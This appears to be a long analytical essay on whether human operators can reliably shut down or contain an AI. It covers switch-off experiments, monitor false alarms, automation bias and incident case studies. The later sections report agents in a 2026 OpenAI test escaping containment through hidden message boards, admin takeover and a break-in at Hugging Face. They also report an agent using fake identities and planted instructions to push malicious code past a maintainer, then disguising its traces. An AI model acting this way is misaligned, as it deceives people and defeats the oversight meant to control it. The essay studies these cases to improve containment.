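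The effects of persuasion also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared in under five months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and the data don't establish whether the effects faded within days or over months.

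In Tuxedage's game, the gatekeeper who released him wrote afterwards that he no longer stood by the decision. A waiting period might catch such a change of mind if the release took effect only after the gatekeeper confirmed it a day later, with no contact with the system in between. But a later change of mind cannot prevent a release that takes effect at once, such as one made by connecting a cable.

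### Switching off a machine that objects

A guard ordered to cut the power may hesitate because the machine seems to mind. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* with a small talking robot that could make facial expressions. Each participant played a puzzle game with the robot for eight minutes, knowing that they would then have to switch it off and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the instruction over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. The experimenter did not repeat the instruction or press anyone to obey.

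All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been agreeable and clever in its suggestions during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages come from groups of only eight and eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. With no refusals among 38 people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 9%, by the same exact method used for the AI-box games.

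Many more people left the robot on in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). The analysis covered 85 participants, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. A voice over the loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of them, the robot objected and expressed fear of being switched off.

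| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter told people | To switch the robot off | That they could switch it off if they liked |
| People who left an objecting robot on | 0 of 38 | 13 of 43 |
| People who left a silent robot on | No such group | 1 of 42 |
| Average delay with an objecting robot | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds, depending on its behaviour | 10.0 seconds |
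| Average delay with a silent robot | No such group | 4.7 seconds |

In the second experiment, people left the robot on 30% of the time when it objected and 2% of the time when it didn't. Some explained that they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. The delays cover only the people who tried to switch the robot off, so they leave out the most reluctant.

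Nobody had ordered the 13 people to act, so strictly speaking they did not refuse anything. The contrast with the first experiment suggests that a clear order matters a great deal, but the robots, participants and games also differed. Two older experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe also suggest that orders matter. In one, every participant followed instructions to give a robot what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum, although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for it. In the other, every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer.

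A half-minute delay would seldom matter in a containment plan like OpenAI's, which allows an hour between an alarming event and a pause. An operator who never acts is the greater danger, and this seems more likely when the plan leaves the shutdown to her discretion. A developer could reduce that risk by giving her an explicit order and enough practice that she isn't afraid of pressing the wrong button.

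How a machine behaves as it shuts down may also affect how people feel about shutting it down again. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants turned off a robotic arm. When its motors cut out abruptly, most participants thought of the robot as dead. When the arm slowly folded inwards first, most thought of it as asleep. The study measured impressions and did not test whether anyone would refuse to turn the robot off.

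In all these experiments, leaving the machine on did no harm, so the participants lacked the strong reason to switch it off that an operator has when they believe a contained AI is dangerous. On the other hand, the participants had known their simple robots for only a few minutes, whereas a technician may have worked with an AI for years and may seriously wonder whether it can suffer.

Evidence about language models is less direct. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports on a study of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Users who tried to say goodbye stayed longer and exchanged more messages when the chatbot pressed them to stay, though some became angry or felt guilty. Leaving a chat is much less final than shutting a system down, and the users had no orders to leave. Users' attachment can also affect a company's decisions. OpenAI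 restored access to GPT-4o in 2025 after users protested, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

The robots could plead only because they were in the room with the person at the switch. A developer can put the switch somewhere the AI cannot send messages, so the operator never hears it object. She would then have to rely on her managers to tell her if the AI had given a good reason to wait.

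## Studies of whether supervisors notice and act in time

An operator willing to refuse an AI's requests and cut its power still has to notice that something is wrong, judge it correctly and act before the harm is done. If the operator managed each of these 80% of the time, independently, they would manage all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Few of the studies involved a machine that hides what it is doing, so they probably flatter her chances against one that does.

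### Attention over a long watch

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Yet engineers who automate a process often leave a person to monitor it for long periods when little happens.

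Bainbridge also argued that automation erodes the skill it relies on. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also take over in the rare, hard cases when the automation fails. But people keep up their skill through routine work, which the machine now does. Suppose the contained AI has configured the server room's network for two years. When the configuration starts to look odd, the technician has to diagnose a network she no longer sets up herself. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described the same loss: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

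Attention can decline within a single working session. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time.

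The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated monitor, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People refused six of the 116 commands the monitor let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's. The commands that got past the monitor were apparently harder for people to recognise too, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to put a person behind such a monitor.

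People stop looking for reasons other than boredom. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. The participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence in front of them. An AI trying to get out of its container would have a strong incentive to hide its failures.

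A better display may not make operators much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors in a step-by-step record of the agent's work. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A developer who relied on operators' opinions of the new display would therefore be misled.

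### Judging a machine's advice

Once the technician has noticed something odd, she may have to choose between her own judgement and the machine's, and automation bias makes her more likely to choose the machine's. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey found in a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

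Some of the best recent experiments are medical, because researchers know the right answer and can record a doctor's opinion before showing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

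Participants followed bad advice much more often when it seemed well supported. The table includes only cases where the advice could have changed the result.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, AI right:** physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Physician right, AI wrong:** physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

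The numbers in the bottom row are small. The physicians also decided themselves whether a citation supported the AI, so those already inclined to agree with it may have rated the citations generously. Still, a physician who ignored the citations would have avoided the harm but also lost much of the benefit. A technician faces the same problem when a contained AI supports its requests with log files, because the logs are usually a good reason to believe it.

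Results in pathology vary. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a mistake after right advice only 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it made their errors larger. A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is more encouraging. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting its error did strict harm.

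Having an AI explain its advice doesn't reliably protect people when the advice is bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Doctors in these experiments could look at the case themselves, but the technician may know only what the AI tells her. If it reports that a backup failed because of a faulty link, she can check the link only with instruments or records that the AI can't alter.

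### Whether weak oversight is better than none

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found evidence that people can't do what the policies ask. He argues that such requirements legitimise flawed systems, so catching a few errors isn't reason enough to keep a poor supervisor. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

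His argument applies to containment when a guard's presence affects what the developer is willing to run. Suppose a company runs a system only because a technician is there to watch it. If she would catch one escape attempt in five, hiring her has made an escape more likely, because the system would otherwise be off. If the company would have run the system anyway, hiring her has made an escape less likely.

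Green blames working conditions as well as human psychology. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. People might do better with more time, and good evidence shows that human judgement is useful under favourable conditions. In the lung pathology trial, specialists reviewed a fairly accurate AI's suggestions on cases they were trained to diagnose, and the suggestions seldom led them into error. The dermatology physicians had the facts of each case and the final say, and made almost five corrections for every right answer they abandoned.

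Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. A plan describes the work before the agent starts, in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission prompt may show one technical command in the middle of a job. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste or technical approach rather than danger. But the rejections show that users who approve commands routinely can still read a proposal and object to it. This is a reason to ask the operator of a contained AI a few substantial questions instead of asking for her approval hundreds of times a day.

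### Why most alarms are false

A developer can have an automated monitor flag suspicious actions for the operator to review, so that she doesn't have to watch everything. But when harmful actions are rare, even a fairly good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the expected numbers are:

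| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are genuine, which is 0.8%, or about one in 126. In general, if a fraction *b* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction *d* of the harmful actions and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are genuine is

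*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The monitor is still useful, since a flagged action is about 79 times as likely to be harmful as an action picked at random. But the technician opens flag after flag and finds routine file transfers. If she dismissed every flag unread, she would be right more than 99% of the time and would save hours of work. If she dismissed a genuine one, she might never find out, so nothing would correct the habit. Telling her to be more careful is a hard way to break it, because it is reasonable for her to expect any single flag to be false.

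The supervisor's errors add to the monitor's. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful actions and the supervisor recognises only half of those flags as genuine, she stops only 40 of the actions.

Reducing false alarms helps, but for half of all flags to be genuine in this example, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 12,500. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real two-stage monitor. A quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Even with the slower check, only about one block in 50 would be justified if one action in 10,000 were dangerous. The miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping its instructions to test the monitor on.

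Developers could also plant harmful-looking actions that can do no damage. If they added 1,000 of these to the million actions and the monitor flagged 80% of them, the technician should refuse about 8% of all the flagged actions. She would have more reason to read each flag, and her managers would learn how many of the planted actions she misses.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. It calls the loss of attention behind such figures "approval fatigue".

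An approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfect reviewer of the million actions in the example would approve 99.99% of them. Two reviewers could both approve 97% of requests even if one refused every dangerous request and the other refused requests at random. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

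Anthropic's planted command meets this requirement, and so does an experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

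| Request | People who answered | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission prompt | Claude Code users | 97% |
| Plan for a piece of work | Claude Code users | 61% |
| Planted dangerous command | 1,053 paid testers | 86% |
| Action beyond the user's instructions | 34 people who approved every action one by one | 40% |

Yan's participants stopped unwanted actions far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were for unwanted actions. Any of these differences could have helped. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

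A second group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow a kind of action, forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about the unwanted actions, they approved two thirds of them, a larger share than the people who had reviewed every action individually. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the difference may not be due to the rules alone. The rules that forbade actions held because the system blocked those actions without consulting anyone. Similarly, a containment plan that forbids connecting the network cable lets people make that decision while they are calm, instead of leaving it to a technician when the AI asks her at 2 a.m.

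### Keeping pace with the machine

The technician could notice every genuine threat and judge it correctly, and still act too late. If the system in the example takes 10,000 actions a day, the monitor produces about 101 flags. At five minutes each, she clears 96 in an eight-hour shift, so she falls about five behind each day. After a month, the backlog is roughly 144 flags, and if she takes them in order, a new one waits a day and a half. To catch up, she would have to spend less time on each flag.

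Experienced users of coding agents tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

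The higher interruption rate suggests that at least some of them are watching. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, so most interruptions were not emergency stops. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, while by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, which leaves plenty of time for attention to wander. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

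A late interruption matters less if someone can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions. If the estimate is about right, a late interruption is usually good enough, but a system that takes 10,000 actions a day would still take about 80 irreversible ones.

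The clearest record of people falling behind comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

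| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, so the record doesn't prove that they stopped paying attention. But each reviewer's visible scrutiny stayed the same as the work grew, and the company made up the difference with automation.

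The company's code did not obviously get worse. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues are cautious because these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, and because they studied a single company that was unusually favourable to AI. The measures would be even less useful for detecting sabotage. If one pull request in 10,000 contained a deliberate back door, the record would contain about 20, too few to change the reversal rate noticeably even if someone found them all.

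A software company can reasonably risk lighter review for much of its code because it can usually reverse a bad change once someone finds the fault. The technician can reasonably take that risk only with requests whose effects she could still undo the next morning.

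## Cases in which people stopped a system, declined to, or refused it

Real incidents put people under pressures that experiments cannot reproduce, such as the fear of starting a war or of halting an oilfield on their own authority. The outcome may have depended on luck, so it helps to judge people's actions by what they knew at the time and what they had the authority to do. Two well-documented cases come from the Cold War and the oil industry, and neither involves AI.

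### Petrov and the missile warning

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. According to the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. That night, Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

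Petrov's job was to report any attack to his superiors. He told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the alert had the computer system's highest reliability rating. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the leadership less time. At first he couldn't move, but then he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported that the system had malfunctioned.

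Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. Radar operators saw no missiles, though under the protocol they were only a support service and he was supposed to rely on the computer readouts. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 checks, which struck him as too good to be true. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he did not completely trust the fairly new system, and his training had led him to expect an all-out attack. He told The Washington Post in 1999, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

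The small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the computers alone would have made Petrov 90% sure of an attack, and a faulty system was nine times as likely as a real enemy to produce a report of exactly five missiles. The odds of an attack then fall from 9 to 1 in favour to even. These figures are invented, but Petrov later put the odds at 50–50 and admitted he had never been certain. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

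It is less clear whether he exceeded his authority. The decision was his as duty officer, but his instructions were to base it on the readouts, and BBC News calls what he did a breach of those instructions. He reported the alarm to headquarters and gave his own interpretation of it, with more confidence than he felt. His superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly. They reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, not for the decision.

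No one knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. BBC News considers a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of 1983. But the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* cites a statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in making its arsenal sound well controlled. If the statement was true of Soviet practice in 1983, though, the absence of missiles on radar might have prevented a strike even if Petrov had reported an attack.

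People often treat Petrov as a model for anyone who supervises a dangerous machine. He resisted automation bias under extreme pressure, and an operator needs the same independence when a contained AI assures her that a request is safe. But his willingness to discount an alarm is a poor guide for her, because she faces the opposite risks. Petrov might have helped to start a nuclear war by reporting a false attack, and he could not have stopped the missiles in a real one. If the operator cuts the power because of a false alarm, the company usually loses some work, but if she dismisses a real one, the AI may get out for good. She would therefore have good reason to cut the power even when the alarm is as likely to be false as real, odds at which Petrov had good reason to wait.

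### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from equipment under maintenance and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people: 165 of the 226 on board and two crew members of a rescue boat.

Some of the oil that fuelled the fire on Piper Alpha came from two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that an emergency valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms could flow back onto it. The oil spread across a floor, spilled to the level below and burned under the pipes that carried high-pressure gas. The pipe from Tartan burst first, at about 22:20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22:40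 and Claymore at about 23:00.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, examined why Claymore took an hour to shut down. *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a study of the conditions behind major accidents by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, summarises his findings. Claymore's operations superintendent asked the platform manager several times about shutting down. The manager did so only after a more senior manager at Occidental, which operated both Claymore and Piper Alpha, ordered it. Cullen concluded that the platform manager had not wanted to take responsibility for stopping production.

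Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching case, *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, gives the more familiar explanation that company pressure to maintain production caused the delay on the linked platforms. Cullen found, more narrowly, that a manager wanted somebody else to make an expensive decision, which can happen even if nobody has told him to keep pumping. The two explanations are compatible, because a manager may avoid responsibility when he expects trouble over lost production. The manager Cullen identified did carry out the order once the company gave it.

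He also had to decide with little information. The first explosions cut communications between the platforms, so he couldn't ask anyone on Piper Alpha how bad the fire was or whether his oil was feeding it. An operator could take that silence as a reason to wait for news or to stop at once. A default-stop rule would have settled this in advance by requiring linked platforms to stop pumping whenever they lost contact with a platform in distress.

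The manager did not refuse an order. His behaviour fits the robot experiments, in which people were more likely to switch a machine off when ordered to than when the choice was theirs. One manager's behaviour on one night is weak evidence, but it adds to the case for telling operators when they must cut the power, rather than only that they may.

It is uncertain how much harm the delay did. Cullen thought that the Tartan gas pipe would probably have burst later if the other platforms had stopped their oil before 22:20. He was less sure that stopping it after that would have made a difference, because by then the escaping gas was feeding the fire. Macleod and Richardson agree that stopping the oil would probably have helped, but think the platforms could not have emptied the gas pipes fast enough to matter. Even a decisive manager would have had about 20 minutes to do most of the good he could.

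On Piper Alpha itself, people tried to start the pumps that sprayed seawater on fires, but smoke and flames kept them from reaching the pumps. They had to be started by hand that night because the staff routinely switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps would not suck anyone in. An earlier audit had recommended changing this practice. The pumps might not have worked anyway, since the explosion may have damaged the system and its nozzles often clogged. The staff had an understandable reason for relying on a manual start, which was to protect colleagues from a danger they could easily picture, but it made the system useless in a disaster that kept people from reaching the switch.

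### The responders at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and had disabled some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents began leaving notes for one another in a service meant for downloading software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when OpenAI staff saw part of what was happening.

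| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No stop that OpenAI reports |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5–6 | The package service had failed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with new restrictions |
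| July 7 | Nothing new that OpenAI reports | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all |
| July 25 | The investigation was continuing | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |

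The clearest chance to intervene early came on June 27, when the on-call staff judged a stop unnecessary. They had investigated the alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym, and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain the decision. Perhaps activity that looked like hacking did not seem alarming in a test of hacking ability. The responders may also not have known how far the agents had gone. Agents had obtained administrator access the day before, but OpenAI mentions responders finding evidence of this only on July 5.

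Money is a less convincing explanation here than it was at Claymore. ExploitGym was an internal test that served no customers, so OpenAI would have lost only some results and time by stopping one run. The staff still decided to let it continue.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves, only that they "advised" against stopping it. In its plan for future incidents, the company promises to clarify who can decide to pause or end an activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June. The staff made a judgement that left the agents running, but they did not refuse the containment plan, since OpenAI mentions no order or rule requiring them to stop the run.

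Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The technical report suggests, more specifically, that what staff knew did not reach their leaders. A team saw the message board in May, and responders identified it in June. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that when responders rebuilt the service in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The responders repaired the service and closed some of the routes the agents had used, without knowing that many agents were working together.

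Just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, the agents reached the public internet again. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is therefore hard to say what a different decision on June 27 would have achieved. If the staff had ended that run and started another the next day, the agents would probably have found another way out, as they did after the rebuild. Ending the run would have helped more if OpenAI had then kept the test switched off until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

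Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it, and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders, who had been investigating the same incident, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

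After an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, the responders stopped the runs, beginning at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved a challenge by the intended method. Over the following hours, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

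OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. By July 23, staff had reported that every job involving the main model's family was shut down. On July 29 they found another version still in use, with little traffic, and stopped that too. The delay came from the difficulty of finding everything that was running, not from the agents resisting, so it is consistent with METR's judgement that agents of early 2026 could not have survived a determined shutdown. An operator who carries out an order promptly can still leave a copy running because nobody has told her about it.

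OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Its new paging rule expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show that an alert is false. Had the rule applied on June 27, the responders would have had to show that the run was safe to let it continue, which would have been difficult given what they had already found.

### A maintainer who rejected the code

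Within days, a person outside any AI company had to refuse an AI directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It gave them real internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

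In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve its code. AISI's technical report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, mentions a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the change. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

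AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and says this is the first time it has seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a simulation, but the code and the pressure on the maintainer were real either way.

This case is the closest one here to a gatekeeper refusing a contained AI. The maintainer had clear authority over the project and could keep the code out by not approving it. The maintainer's position was otherwise easier than a technician's, because the request came from strangers and rejecting it probably did the project little harm. A technician gets her requests from a system her employer has told her to look after, and if she refuses one, a backup may fail.

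Nobody had warned the maintainer, who had no training as a last barrier and no reason to know that AISI was running a test. AISI does not say whether the maintainer suspected that an AI had made the submission. It may not have mattered, since careful reviewers would reject malicious code from a human too. An operator may likewise do better to ask whether a request is safe than to try to tell whether the system is manipulating her.

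The agent also tried to get around human judgement by sending people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and by planting instructions where it expected other automated systems to find them. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only inside a secure environment built for the purpose. A careful maintainer offers no protection where an automated system accepts the code instead. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges some of the agents' actions had limited real effects.

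AISI credits good practice and human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes, but admits that in several cases they were only narrowly avoided. Prevention depended on people's vigilance, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A maintainer who refuses an agent's code protects only their own project, because an agent that can easily create new identities can take the same code, or a better version, to another project whose maintainer is busier or more trusting.

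AISI's own staff stopped the agents quickly once they knew what was happening. On July 28, a general security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI's responders had taken several times as long nine days earlier, but they had a much larger system to search and a less obvious sign of trouble. AISI's team quickly found a malicious submission on a public website. However, the unauthorised behaviour had begun on July 25, and for about three days the only people who could have stopped it were the ones the agents were trying to deceive.

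### Attachment and protest

People may also take a machine's side because they care about it. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, produced discriminatory or hateful language. After long conversations with it, he became convinced it was sentient. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described being switched off as something like death, and he argued that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google reviewed and rejected his claims. It put him on leave in June for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

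Lemoine took LaMDA's side against Google, his employer, first with executives and then in public, and lost his job for it. His role was limited to talking to the model and reporting what he found. He did not control its servers, and Google had not ordered him to shut it down, so he had no opportunity to refuse a containment plan. He also did not try to release the model. Developers choosing gatekeepers should take his case seriously because he was a technically trained insider whose job was to look for faults in the system. If someone like him had controlled the power, an order to cut it would have conflicted with his conscience.

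He was also unusual. Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. This is one of the few cases where we know roughly how many people were in a similar position. Google's statement covers only those who spoke up, and others may have had milder doubts that they kept to themselves. LaMDA was also weaker than later models and had not tried to recruit him.

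In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or confidant, while others preferred its style or had built their work around it. Within about a day, OpenAI said that paying customers could have it back.

None of these users was an operator who could keep the model running or restart it. OpenAI had withdrawn it as an old product, and nobody had suggested that it was trying to escape. No member of staff is known to have refused an order to switch it off. The users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions, and the company's managers changed their minds. If something similar happened during a safety shutdown, managers might never ask the technician to cut the power, even if the technician was willing to do it.

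OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day. Many of its users objected again, but this time the company went ahead. The August 2025 decision to retire the model had been easy to reverse because keeping an old model available cost OpenAI little. A company that believed a model was dangerous would have much stronger reasons to resist such protests, although it would have to persuade users who relied on the model every day and saw no danger in it.

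### Why the cases give no rate

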